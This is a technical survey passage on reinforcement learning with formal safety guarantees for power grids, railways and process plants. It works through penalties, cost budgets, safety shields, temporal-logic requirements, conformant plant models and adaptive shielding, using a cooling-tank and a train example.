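# Reinforcement learning with formal safety guarantees for critical infrastructure

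## Learned controllers, critical infrastructure and what a formal guarantee says

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a rule for making decisions by trying actions, observing the results and adjusting the rule to favour the actions that earned the most reward. Researchers have applied it to the control of power grids, railways and industrial plants, where it can find strategies that outperform hand-tuned rules. These systems have limits that no controller may break, such as the maximum current in a line, the minimum distance between two trains or the maximum pressure in a reactor. Learning by trial and error does not prove that a controller will stay within them. A formal safety guarantee is a mathematical proof that a limit will not be broken under stated assumptions. The researchers discussed here try to provide such proofs for learned controllers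 without giving up too much performance.

### One control loop

A tank supplies cooling water to a chemical reactor. A pump fills the tank, the cooling circuit drains it, and the price of electricity changes through the day. The operator wants to pump when electricity is cheap, but the level must never fall below 1 metre, because the circuit would then draw air. Control engineers call the physical system being controlled the "plant". Here the plant is the tank with its pump and pipes; elsewhere it may be a grid or a train.

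Every 15 minutes the controller reads the state $s_t$: the level, the outflow, the pump's speed and the price. It chooses an action $a_t$, a new pump speed. The plant moves to its next state, and the learning algorithm receives a reward $r_t$, a single number, in this case minus the electricity bill for that quarter of an hour. The rule that maps each state to an action is the policy, written $\pi$. It is usually a neural network, and learning consists of adjusting the network's weights so as to raise the expected discounted return,

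$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a euro saved a hundred steps from now (25 hours for the tank) counts as about 37 cents.

The formal model of this loop is the Markov decision process. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Krasowski and colleagues also assume that the controller observes the whole state to within a bounded precision and that $T$ does not change over time. Real equipment can violate both assumptions.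 If wear in the pump's bearing reduces its flow and no sensor measures the wear, the four readings above are not a full state, and the transition function changes as the bearing ages.

The algorithm normally has no access to $T$, so it has to learn from samples, which means trying actions whose consequences it cannot yet predict. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) gives this exploration as one reason why reinforcement learning is unsafe during training, and adds that the finished policy has no guarantee either.

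### The layers of infrastructure control

Operational technology is equipment that senses or changes something in the physical world. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the term in its 2023 security guide for industrial control, building automation and transport systems. The controllers in operational technology work in layers, with the fastest and simplest devices closest to the hardware.

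| Layer | Power grid | Railway | Process plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | A relay opens a circuit breaker when it detects a short circuit | An interlocking holds a signal at red while another train occupies the route | An interlock shuts the feed valve when reactor pressure passes its limit |
| Fast regulation | A voltage regulator adjusts a generator's excitation | A speed controller adjusts traction and braking | A flow controller moves a valve to hold its target |
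| Supervisory set-points | Control-centre software sends generators new output targets | Traffic-management software sends trains new target speeds | An optimiser chooses the temperatures and flows that the loops below must hold |
| Operator decisions | A dispatcher reconnects lines at a substation to relieve an overload | A dispatcher decides which of two late trains goes first | A shift operator decides whether to cut production |

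Reinforcement learning is attractive mostly in the middle and upper layers. *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis* (2026) lists voltage regulation, frequency control, demand response and energy storage among the grid tasks to which researchers have applied it. For railways, *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) cites work by Schneider and colleagues on capacity and traffic management. The motive is clearest for the grid. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark that major transmission system operators (the companies that run high-voltage networks) helped to design, cites the growing strain on human operators, the limits of conventional solvers on realistic networks and the very large number of possible actions. Twenty switches, each open or closed, allow about a million configurations. A policy trained in a simulator can propose one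 of them almost at once, whereas an optimiser would have to search afresh. *RL2Grid* also lists hard physical constraints among the open problems.

Current practice is more cautious. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Most of the uses it lists for the operational layers are detection, prediction and advice to operators. CISA advises, almost without qualification, against letting large language models make safety decisions.

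Relays and interlocks will act if a learned controller errs, but they protect the plant by taking equipment out of service. A tripped line shifts its load onto neighbouring lines, and an emergency shutdown stops production and stresses the equipment. An operator therefore still wants some assurance that the controller will not keep driving the plant to the point where protection has to act.

### Why penalties and average limits permit rare violations

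Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the level falls below the 1-metre limit discourages the policy from breaking the limit, but the policy will still risk doing so when the expected savings exceed the expected penalty. Suppose that keeping the tank low saves €5 a day and adds a probability $p$ per day of breaking the limit, and that the penalty is €10,000. The policy with the highest expected return keeps the tank low whenever $10{,}000\,p < 5$, which means breaking the limit less than once every 2,000 days on average, or about five and a half years. Raising the penalty lowers this threshold, but no finite penalty brings it to zero.

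Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) observe in *SB-TRPO* that methods which weigh safety costs against reward tend to produce unsafe policies when the weight is small and overly cautious policies that fail at their task when it is large, and that results depend heavily on tuning. Könighofer and colleagues' experiments with a simulated delivery drone show the unsafe outcome. Wind had a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course at each step, and each crash into a building reduced its reward. The unprotected learner still settled on the shortest and narrowest route between the buildings, which carried a relatively high risk of collision.

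A more principled approach takes safety out of the reward. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost $c$, which is zero in acceptable states and positive in unsafe ones, and looks for

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d.$$

The designer now chooses a budget $d$ instead of a penalty weight. Wagner and colleagues note that this suits battery charge or wear, where some loss is acceptable. It suits a catastrophic event poorly, because any positive $d$ explicitly permits a certain amount of it. A typical budget in Safety Gymnasium, a common test suite, is 25.

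An average also doesn't show how violations are distributed across episodes. If each unsafe step has an undiscounted cost of 1, a policy that spends one step below the limit in one episode out of a hundred has an expected cost of 0.01. A policy that spends a hundred steps below the limit in one episode out of ten thousand has the same expected cost, but its chance of a violation is a hundredth as large. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) compares a limit on expected cumulative cost with a limit on the probability of leaving the safe region at any time in an episode. With a suitable choice of cost, the first limit implies the second, but the two are not equivalent.

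The average is also taken over starting conditions. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) identifies this as a cause of failure, since a policy can meet its budget overall while remaining unsafe from certain states. One remedy is to limit the expected cost at every step: $\mathbb{E}_\pi[c_t \mid s_t] \le \epsilon$. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) considers this indispensable for avoiding accidents and damage. It is much closer to what an engineer means by a limit, though with $\epsilon$ above zero it still only limits an average.

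Setting the budget for expected cost to zero would, in theory, reduce the probability of violations to zero, because costs are never negative. Wagner and colleagues build their method on this fact. But a learning algorithm can only estimate the expected cost from a finite number of episodes. Wagner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their method converges to zero cost when the number of states and actions is finite. For the version they run, they prove only that sufficiently small updates bring local improvement.

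The sampling problem is severe for rare events. Mestres and colleagues show that each policy update needs at least $2B^2\ln(4/\delta)/\epsilon^2$ simulated episodes to keep the sampling error of the constraint below $\epsilon$ with a failure probability of $\delta$, where $B$ bounds the size of a single estimate. For $B = 1$ and $\epsilon = \delta = 0.01$, this is roughly 120,000 episodes per update, and a second term, for the gradient, grows with the number of network weights. The probability of an event that happens once in a thousand episodes is still smaller than that margin of error. Mestres and colleagues also acknowledge that their robot experiments do not meet all the assumptions of the theory.

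### Soft constraints, probabilistic guarantees and hard guarantees

Penalties and cost budgets are soft constraints, which push the policy towards safety during learning but give no proof that the result is safe. Krasowski and colleagues say the main advantage of soft constraints is that they need no explicit model of the plant, and recommend them where unsafe actions cause no major damage. They also warn that such training can go wrong even after long practice, if the reward omits a detail that matters or the trained policy meets states unlike any in its training.

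A probabilistic guarantee is a proof that the probability of breaking the limit is no higher than a stated value. It is useful when nobody can put firm bounds on the disturbances. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of sensors that fail rarely but with serious consequences. Assuming that the sensors never fail is too optimistic, but if the model lets them fail at any time, no action is provably safe. The stated probability means little without a period of time. If a controller has a one in ten thousand chance of a violation each hour, independent of other hours, it has a 58% chance of at least one violation in a year of continuous operation. Könighofer and colleagues therefore usually compute the risk over a fixed horizon, such as the length of a mission.

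A hard guarantee is a proof that the limit is never broken as long as the stated assumptions hold. Krasowski and colleagues consider it necessary wherever failures are disastrous, and they name energy grids as an example. It makes the controller more cautious, because a worst-case proof gives an improbable disturbance the same weight as a likely one. In practice, a hard guarantee is also closer to a probabilistic one than it sounds. If its assumptions fail with probability $q$ in a given year, the operator has a bound of $q$ on the chance of a violation in that year.

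The guarantee claimed for a controller has to match what its method delivers. Some controllers add a projection layer, which moves any infeasible action to the nearest feasible one and so looks like hard enforcement. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) reports a case with a maximum voltage violation of 0.0104 per unit, about 1% of nominal voltage. The violation was operationally tolerable, but the review concludes that such a layer gives no hard guarantee without a fallback. It recommends that designers declare the permitted limits and report violations in the same terms as the guarantee they claim.

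### What a formal proof establishes

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually carried out by computer, to show that every behaviour of a model meets a requirement. Because the proof must cover every case, rather than the finite number examined in testing, the requirement must be unambiguous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples: the level of a water tank never falls below 1 litre, and a valve, once open, stays open for at least three seconds.

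Most methods cover all cases by overestimating what could happen. In the scheme of Krasowski and colleagues, the verifier computes a set that contains every state the plant could reach after a proposed action. It then checks that every state in the set is permitted and offers at least one safe action. Because the set may also include states the plant could not reach, the check sometimes rejects a safe action, but it never accepts an unsafe one.

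The cooling tank is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose the level starts at 1.6 metres or more, the circuit never lowers it by more than 0.3 metres in 15 minutes, and the pump reaches full speed within 15 minutes of a command and then at least matches the outflow. Suppose also that any reading below 1.6 metres triggers a command to run the pump at full speed. After a reading of 1.6 metres or more, the level cannot fall below 1.3 metres before the next reading. If that next reading is below 1.6 metres, the pump starts, and the level falls by at most another 0.3 metres while the pump gathers speed, so it stays at 1.0 metres or higher. The level cannot fall again until a reading of 1.6 metres or more returns control to the policy, and the same argument applies from there.

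This is a hard guarantee, and it holds for any learned policy. Like every such guarantee, it is conditional on the model and the assumptions holding. If a pipe bursts and drains half a metre from the tank in 15 minutes, the level can fall below its limit even though the proof is correct. The model therefore has to be conformant, which means that its predicted behaviours include everything the real plant can do within the stated conditions. Krasowski and colleagues state that provably safe reinforcement learning is not applicable where no such model exists. Könighofer and colleagues add that the proof covers only what the model describes. It can establish that the controller never enters a state marked "collision", but not that a camera will recognise the obstacle.

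### Three places for the guarantee

In the tank example, the guarantee comes from a safety filter, a separate component that checks each action the policy proposes against the rule and overrides it when necessary. The proof does not involve the neural network. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) likewise uses learning for strategic decisions and a deterministic filter to enforce feasibility. Because the filter does not depend on what the network has learned, the protection applies from the first training step and continues after retraining.

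A designer can instead build the guarantee into the policy's structure. For the tank, the last layer of the network could output the larger of two numbers, the learned pump speed and a fixed function of the level that equals full speed below 1.6 metres. The policy then satisfies the rule whatever its weights are, so training can adjust them freely. The difficulty is finding a structure that guarantees the requirement and still allows good policies.

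The remaining option is to train an ordinary network and then prove something about the result. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes proofs about a single decision from closed-loop proofs, which cover how the network and the plant act on each other over time. A single-decision proof for the tank would show that the network commands full speed for every possible reading below 1.6 metres. This alone does not establish that the level stays above 1 metre, which also depends on how fast the tank drains. Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can pass such a check at every step and still violate safety through errors that build up over many steps. Closed-loop proofs address this but require far more computation. Both kinds of proof apply only to the exact weights that the verifier examined, so retraining the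 network means repeating them, and they do not protect the plant while the network is still learning.

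## Stating the safety requirement and bounding the errors of the plant model

A safety guarantee can come from a filter, from the policy's structure or from a proof about the trained weights. In each case, the engineers first have to specify what the policy may change, write down the limit it must respect, and bound how far the real plant can depart from the model used in the proof.

### What the learned controller may change

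A policy can advise an operator, send set-points to existing regulators or drive the actuators itself. If it only advises, the operator of the cooling tank reads a suggested pump schedule and decides whether to enter it. Safety then depends on the operator's judgement, which no mathematical proof covers. An operator who accepts every suggestion within seconds is in effect letting the policy choose the set-points. It is safer to test each suggestion against a model of the plant before the operator sees it.

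Now suppose the policy sends level targets to an existing regulator, which holds the level within 0.2 metres of its target. A rule that rejects any target below 1.2 metres is enough to keep the level above 1 metre, without any proof about the network. The guarantee then depends on the regulator staying within 0.2 metres however often and abruptly the policy moves the target. Its designers may never have tested that, since human operators tend to move targets slowly.

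Set-points also act on the plant indirectly. Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026), in *Power System CBFs*, build a safety filter for power grids from control barrier functions (CBFs), which limit how fast the plant may approach the edge of its safe set. The filter corrects two set-points of each generator: the voltage reference of the exciter, which feeds the rotor winding, and a power reference of the governor, which regulates the turbine. On a standard test network with four generators, the voltage reference first appears in the fourth derivative of the terminal voltage, and the power reference in the third derivative of the generator's speed. In each case, one of these differentiations comes from a smoothing stage that Albustami and colleagues add because some regulators feed the set-point straight into an algebraic equation. The proof has to include every stage between set-point and output,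 and the filter has to act early enough for its correction to pass through them.

If the policy sets the pump speed directly, the proof cannot rely on a regulator. It must follow the water level from one reading to the next, as the argument for the 1.6-metre rule did, and allow for the pump's response time. The proof is easier when the policy has fewer actions to choose from. In the simplest train model in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the controller can only brake fully or accelerate fully. Braking is always acceptable in that model, so the proof only has to establish when the train may accelerate. In another version, the policy can command any acceleration between these extremes, and the proof has to cover every value.

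The engineers also decide which protections the policy cannot alter. If a low-level interlock covers the same hazard, has its own sensor and logic, and has settings the policy cannot change, the proof about the learned controller no longer has to rule out damage, only shutdowns. If the interlock and the controller read the same faulty sensor, both fail.

The controller's limit should be set a margin inside the protection limit. Albustami and colleagues note that a frequency error above 0.5 Hz, or a voltage more than 5% from nominal, can trip protection relays and, in severe cases, cause cascading disconnections. Once a relay has opened a line, the policy is controlling a different network from the one in the proof.

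### Writing the requirement as a formula

The simplest formal requirement is a state constraint, a condition on the plant's current state that must hold at all times. Engineers often write the constraint as a function $h$ that is zero or positive exactly when the state is acceptable. For the voltage $v$ at a bus, a point where grid lines meet, Albustami and colleagues use $h = (v - v_{\min})(v_{\max} - v)$, which is positive between the two limits and negative outside them.

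Requirements about sequences or deadlines need temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. $\mathbf{G}\,\varphi$ ("globally") means that the condition $\varphi$ holds now and at every later moment. $\mathbf{F}_{[0,a]}\,\varphi$ ("finally") means that $\varphi$ holds at some moment within the next $a$ units of time. The arrow $\rightarrow$ means "if ..., then ...", and $\wedge$ means "and".

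For the loading of a power line $\ell$ with current $I_\ell$, the basic requirement is

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(|I_\ell| \le I_\ell^{\max}\big).$$

Grid operators usually want more than this. Under the N−1 rule, the network must also survive the loss of any one component. Let $I_\ell^{(k)}$ be the current that line $\ell$ would carry, given the present state, if component $k$ failed. The requirement becomes

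$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(|I_\ell^{(k)}| \le I_\ell^{\max}\big)\quad\text{for every component } k \text{ and every remaining line } \ell.$$

Suppose two parallel lines can carry 100 megawatts each and now carry 60 each. They meet the basic requirement, but if one trips, the other has to carry 120. The N−1 rule therefore limits their combined load to 100. The rule also requires many more checks. In a network of 200 lines, checking the remaining 199 after the loss of each line gives 39,800 conditions in every state.

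Lines heat up slowly, so an operator may accept a higher emergency current $I_\ell^{\mathrm{em}}$ for a short time. With time in minutes and a limit of 15 minutes as an example, the requirement for a single failure is

$$\mathbf{G}\,\Big(\mathrm{trip}_k \rightarrow \mathbf{G}\big(|I_\ell| \le I_\ell^{\mathrm{em}}\big) \wedge \mathbf{F}_{[0,15]}\,\mathbf{G}\big(|I_\ell| \le I_\ell^{\max}\big)\Big).$$

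The lines can now carry more before the failure, because the controller has time to relieve the overload afterwards. But the proof must then cover what the controller does in those 15 minutes.

A train has a movement authority, the stretch of track that the signalling system has cleared for it. If $x$ is the position of the front of the train and $e$ is the end of the authority, the requirement is $\mathbf{G}\,(x \le e)$. Feng and colleagues write it in differential dynamic logic, which was designed for systems that mix software decisions with continuous motion:

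$$\mathrm{Init} \rightarrow [(\mathrm{Ctrl};\,\mathrm{Plant})^*]\; x \le e.$$

Ctrl is the controller's decision and Plant is the motion that follows, which lasts at most $T$ seconds. The asterisk means that the pair repeats any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The formula means that if the train starts in a state that satisfies Init, it never passes $e$, however many decisions the controller makes.

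The condition $x \le e$ must always hold, but it does not specify when a controller must brake. A train 10 metres from $e$ and travelling towards it at 30 metres per second satisfies the condition but is certain to violate it. Mitsch's *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* therefore separates the static safety condition from the predictive condition, which establishes that an action taken now will keep the static condition true later. He points out that some specification languages, such as signal temporal logic, require engineers to write predictive conditions by hand. In his framework, engineers state only the static condition and the model, and derive the predictive condition during the proof.

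For the train, the proof yields a condition for accelerating. With speed $v$, acceleration $A$ and braking rate $B$, the train may accelerate only if

$$x + vT + \tfrac{1}{2}AT^2 + \frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B} \le e.$$

The terms after $x$ are the distance covered before the next decision and the braking distance from the higher speed reached by then. At 30 m/s, with $A = 0.5$ m/s², $B = 1$ m/s² and $T = 1$ s, they add up to about 495 metres.

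The tank's requirement is $\mathbf{G}\,(L \ge 1)$, where $L$ is the level in metres. A reactor might need both a pressure limit and a deadline, for example $\mathbf{G}\,(p \le 10)$ together with $\mathbf{G}\,(p \ge 8 \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,2]}\,\mathrm{closed})$. In words, the pressure never exceeds 10 bar, and whenever it reaches 8 bar the feed valve is closed within two seconds.

Some safety requirements apply to a whole trajectory rather than to individual states. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, give the example of a vehicle whose average speed over a set period must stay under a limit. A single speed reading cannot reveal a violation, so they label whole trajectories as safe or unsafe. The alternative is to add a memory to the state, such as a running average or a timer, which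 turns the requirement back into a state constraint but makes the model larger.

### How a plant can meet its requirement and still come to harm

A proof covers only the limits in the formula. The tank's formula has no upper limit, so a controller that runs the pump at full speed all day satisfies it even while the tank overflows. Albustami and colleagues define a safe grid by its frequencies and voltages but not its line currents, so a controller could meet their definition and still overload a line.

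Delays are easy to overlook. The tank's 1.6-metre rule assumed that the pump reaches full speed within 15 minutes of a command. If an operator has to approve the command and takes a further 15 minutes, the level can fall by another 0.3 metres, to 0.7 metres. The same mistake on the railway would be to let the train accelerate whenever it could still stop from its present speed. At 30 metres per second, it needs 450 metres to stop. If it accelerates for one second when exactly 450 metres remain, it then needs 465 metres to stop but has only about 420, so it overruns by about 45 metres.

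Sampling can also introduce a delay. Albustami and colleagues prove their main result for a filter that acts continuously, but a real filter computes a command and holds it until the next sample. They show that the plant can then exceed the limit between samples by an amount proportional to the sampling interval. Designers can allow for this by tightening the limit or sampling faster.

Sensor errors have a similar effect. If the tank's sensor reads up to 0.1 metres too high, a reading of 1.6 can mean a true level of 1.5, and the level can then drop to 0.9 before the pump stops the fall. Raising the threshold to 1.7 restores the proof. Each such correction is simple once someone has listed the error, but a theorem prover will not detect that a sensor error is missing, because the proof is correct without it.

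### A model that contains the real plant

The train example assumed level track. On a 1% downhill gradient, gravity takes about 0.1 metres per second squared off the braking rate, and the stopping distance from 30 metres per second grows from 450 to about 499 metres. A conformant model has to allow for this. One way is to add a disturbance:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) + w_t, \qquad w_t \in W.$$

The function $f$ is the engineer's best prediction. The model is conformant if the set $W$ contains every error $f$ can make within the stated conditions. A hard guarantee must then hold for every sequence of values from $W$. Mitsch expresses the same idea as a game in which an adversary picks the disturbance after the network acts, and the plant then runs for up to $T$ seconds before the network can respond.

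The best bounds come from physics. The pipe and the circuit's pump limit how fast water can leave the tank, and this bound holds in all conditions short of a burst. Where physics gives no useful bound, engineers rely on manufacturers' figures or measurements and must state the conditions in which these apply, because a braking rate measured on dry rails, for example, may not hold on rails covered in wet leaves.

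Many unknowns are constants rather than disturbances. A particular train has a particular braking strength, which the engineer may know only to lie between 0.8 and 1.1 metres per second squared. Treating it as a disturbance that can change every second is sound, since this only adds behaviours to the model, but it is wasteful, because a measurement taken now then gives no information about the next minute. If it is treated as a fixed parameter, each measurement can narrow the range for the rest of the journey. Wide ranges reduce performance, and a later section explains how to measure the loss.

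### Why power models are hard to simplify

A detailed grid model mixes two kinds of equation. Albustami and colleagues write it as

$$\dot{x}_d = f(x_d, x_a, u, w), \qquad 0 = g(x_d, x_a, u, w).$$

The dynamic variables $x_d$, such as generator speeds, change gradually. The algebraic variables $x_a$, such as bus voltages, instantly take the values that balance the power flows. The set-points are $u$, and the loads and other uncontrolled injections are $w$.

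In a direct-current circuit, a sudden rise in load can push the voltage below its limit before any controller can act. A source with voltage $E$ supplies a load of power $P$ through a resistance $R$, so the voltage $v$ at the load must satisfy $v(E - v) = RP$. In units where $E = 1$ and $R = 0.1$, a load of 0.4 gives a voltage of 0.958. If the load jumps to 0.5, the voltage drops at once to 0.947, below the usual limit of 0.95. The equation also has a second solution at a much lower voltage. The two solutions are equal when $P$ reaches 2.5, and above that load no voltage satisfies the equation.

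Engineers often simplify such models by Kron reduction, which eliminates the algebraic variables and leaves only equivalent connections between generators. Albustami and colleagues object that the eliminated variables include the bus voltages, so one can no longer express a voltage limit or prove that a controller respects it. A sound simplification would need a bound on the error it introduces into every voltage, for every pattern of load. Since the permitted band is only 5% either side of nominal, a loose bound could easily be as wide as the band itself.

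Albustami and colleagues therefore keep the full model, which requires further assumptions. The algebraic equations must have a locally unique solution, which fails where the two solutions of the small circuit meet. The equations must also be smooth, which excludes the moments when a limiter, a deadband or a switch acts. The proof also needs bounds on both the size of the loads and how fast they change, because a bus voltage moves as fast as the loads do. A sudden load jump like the one above breaks that assumption, and so does a generator trip. The proof therefore covers the periods between such events. If an event pushes the grid outside its limits, bringing it back is a separate problem that Albustami and colleagues leave out of scope.

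### What measured data can support

If no physical bound exists, an engineer can fit $W$ to records by subtracting the model's prediction from what the plant did at each recorded step, then choosing a set that contains all the differences. Later differences may still fall outside this set.

Suppose the operator of the tank has 999 records of how far the level fell in 15 minutes with the pump off, and uses the largest fall as the bound. If all the falls are independent draws from the same distribution, the next one exceeds that bound with a probability of up to 1 in 1,000. A day has 96 such intervals, so if the pump stayed off, the fall could exceed the bound about once every ten days. Adding a safety margin above the largest record helps, but the records alone do not show how large the margin must be.

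A statistical guarantee therefore contains two probabilities, a bound on the probability of a violation and the confidence that this bound is correct. The confidence is needed because an unlucky sample can make a dangerous plant look safe. For example, if none of 4,603 independent test runs breaks a limit, an engineer can claim with 99% confidence that the probability of a violation is at most 1 in 1,000 per run.

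Prashant and Easwaran apply this kind of reasoning to the trained policy, without a plant model. They sample trajectories and use them to draw two boundaries around the safe states, one stricter than the other. They then use a generative network to produce new states between the two boundaries, and train the policy further from these states to shrink the region of doubt. The resulting bounds hold only if the sampled trajectories represent those in deployment. Prashant and Easwaran call this assumption trivial, yet their introduction lists differences between training and deployment among the obstacles to safe learning. The assumption is strong for infrastructure because a heat wave changes the loads on every line at once, and trajectories sampled during a year of mild weather include no heat waves.

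### Justified Speculative Control

Every method so far can fail because the model is wrong, so it would help to detect when it is. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), Fulton and Platzer proposed Justified Speculative Control, a learning scheme that checks its model at every step.

Working offline, an engineer writes a model in differential dynamic logic that states the conditions under which the controller may take each action, then uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that every permitted action is safe. The ModelPlex tool turns this model into two monitors, which are simple arithmetic checks with their own correctness proofs. The controller monitor takes a state and an action and returns "true" if the model permits that action. The model monitor takes the previous state, the last action and the present state, and returns "true" if the model's equations allow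 that transition.

At each step, the learning agent first runs the model monitor on the last transition. If the result is "true", the agent chooses only among the actions that the controller monitor permits, and it can use any learning algorithm to find the best of them. If the result is "false", the agent may choose any action. Fulton and Platzer prove that, as long as the model is accurate, every state the agent reaches is safe from the first training step onwards. The theorem assumes that the agent observes the whole state.

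Fulton and Platzer tested the scheme in a simulation of adaptive cruise control, where a car has to follow another without hitting it. They compared it with ordinary Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table of the expected return of each action in each state. After 100,000 training steps, they ran both policies from 12,848 starting states. The ordinary policy crashed from 10,492 of them and the protected policy from none. But the protected policy fell too far behind the car in front from 12,375 starting states and followed it properly from only 473, against 72 for the ordinary policy. The ordinary policy fell too far behind from only 2,284, which contradicts Fulton and Platzer's statement that their method did so less often. The safety requirement covered only collisions, so a car that falls far behind still satisfies it.

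In a further experiment, the simulator departed from the model with a probability of 5%, moving the cars two units closer together than the equations allowed. The protected policy now crashed from three to seven starting states, depending on how long it had trained. A variant rewarded the agent, after a mismatch, for returning to states where the model was accurate. It crashed from two starting states instead of three at the 5% error rate, and from 34 instead of 41 at 50%. These differences are small and reported without error bars, so they are weak evidence for the variant.

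Allowing any action after a mismatch is defensible because, if the model is wrong, its list of safe actions is no longer justified and may omit the right response. This is still hard to accept for a power grid or a railway, because the guarantee ends when the plant begins to behave unexpectedly. Mitsch describes a more cautious arrangement, in which the monitor switches to a fallback controller. The fallback also needs a proof, which has to rest on a broader model than the one that failed.

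Either response may come too late, because the model monitor can check a transition only after it has happened. Suppose the 1% downhill gradient begins where the train starts its final braking. The monitor detects the mismatch after one second, but the train is already braking as hard as it can and will overrun by up to 49 metres.

The monitor also depends on how the engineers wrote the model. In one of Fulton and Platzer's examples, it requires the new speed to exactly equal the old speed plus acceleration times time. Real speed sensors are noisy, so their readings would fail this check almost constantly. A usable monitor needs a model that allows a range of values, but a wide range can cause the monitor to miss a real fault.

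### Proving the limits once and estimating the plant in operation

Feng and colleagues, including Platzer, extend this scheme to design a shield that starts with cautious assumptions about the plant and relaxes them as measurements arrive. They avoid a new proof each time by proving safety with the bounds left as symbols in the formula.

In one train model, a commanded acceleration $u$ produces an actual acceleration $\theta u + \varphi$, where $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are unknown constants. The controller has only a lower bound $\underline{\theta}$ on $\theta$ and an upper bound $\bar{\varphi}$ on $\varphi$, so a braking command of $B$ guarantees a deceleration of at least $\underline{\theta}B - \bar{\varphi}$. With $B = 1$, $\underline{\theta} = 0.7$ and $\bar{\varphi} = 0.1$, a train at 30 metres per second must allow 750 metres to stop. If measurements raise $\underline{\theta}$ to 0.9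 and lower $\bar{\varphi}$ to 0.02, the distance falls to about 511 metres.

The engineers prove four things in advance, for all values of the bounds: every state that satisfies a chosen condition, the invariant, is safe; every permitted action keeps the invariant true; at least one permitted action always exists; and tighter bounds never make an acceptable state unacceptable, so new knowledge cannot leave the train without a permitted action. They also prove that each formula for updating a bound is valid. The case studies involved 32 proof tasks in total, and KeYmaera X completed 27 of them automatically or with trivial help. Feng and colleagues estimate that an experienced user can complete each of the other five in under an hour.

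The estimation happens in operation. In a more demanding model the unknown is the slope of the track, which changes along the route. Let $f(x)$ be the extra acceleration that the slope causes at position $x$. The engineers must know a maximum for $f$ and a rate $k$ that limits how fast it can change per metre. A noisy measurement $\omega_i$ at position $x_i$ then gives a bound for the present position:

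$$f(x) \le \omega_i + k\,|x - x_i| + \sigma z_\varepsilon.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the sensor noise, which has a normal distribution, and $z_\varepsilon$ is the number of standard deviations that the noise exceeds with probability $\varepsilon$, about 5.6 for $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$. If $\sigma$ is 0.1 metres per second squared, one measurement has a noise margin of 0.56, more than half the train's braking power. Averaging 25 measurements reduces the margin to 0.11, but most of them come from further back along the track, which makes the term with $k$ larger. A second learned policy determines how many measurements to combine and when.

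Each such update uses part of a safety budget, the total probability of error that the engineers accept. When the budget runs out, the estimates stop improving, but the shield continues to work. The policy that manages the budget must not have access to the measured values, because it could then discard all but the most favourable ones. It also may not use the same measurement in two control cycles. Feng and colleagues prove that, under these rules and with a budget of $\varepsilon$, the plant stays safe for the whole run with a probability of at least $1 - \varepsilon$. The guarantee is probabilistic, although the proofs about the train's motion are as strict as those of Fulton and Platzer.

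They tested it in simulations of trains, a robot that had to find a bridge in the dark, and aircraft collision avoidance. The table gives the average return after training (higher is better) and the average number of crashes during training without a shield.

| Task | Return without shield | Return with fixed bounds | Return with adaptive bounds | Training crashes without shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
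| Train on one known hill route | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on varied tracks, slope changes fast relative to sensor noise | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Train on varied tracks, slope changes slowly relative to sensor noise | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot crossing a river | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

Neither kind of shield allowed a crash during or after training. On the train tasks, the adaptive bounds recovered about half to nine tenths of the return lost with the fixed ones. With fixed bounds, the robot never learned to cross the river because it could not use its observations of the bridge. The shield added at most 15% to the training time. All figures are averages over three runs.

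The absence of crashes shows that the software works, but it cannot confirm the stated probabilities. On all the tasks except the hill route, the budget was one in ten million per episode, far too small to test with a few thousand episodes. The budgets also add up across episodes, so the total for 4,000 episodes is 4 in 10,000.

The guarantee depends on whether a real railway meets the assumptions. Some are easy to check. For example, a track survey can establish the steepest gradient and how quickly the gradient changes. Feng and colleagues contrast this with methods that describe the unknown by a Gaussian process, a statistical model of functions, whose assumptions they consider nearly impossible to validate by experiment. But their own noise model has a similar weakness, because a margin of 5.6 standard deviations is correct only if the normal distribution holds for errors that occur once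 in a hundred million readings, and few sensors have a record long enough to show that. If the noise is bounded, their method can use inequalities that do not depend on the shape of the distribution, as it does for the train on the hill route. The model also treats $\theta$ and $\varphi$ as constants, so brake wear can invalidate a bound that was correct when the shield computed it.

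## Computing which states and actions are safe

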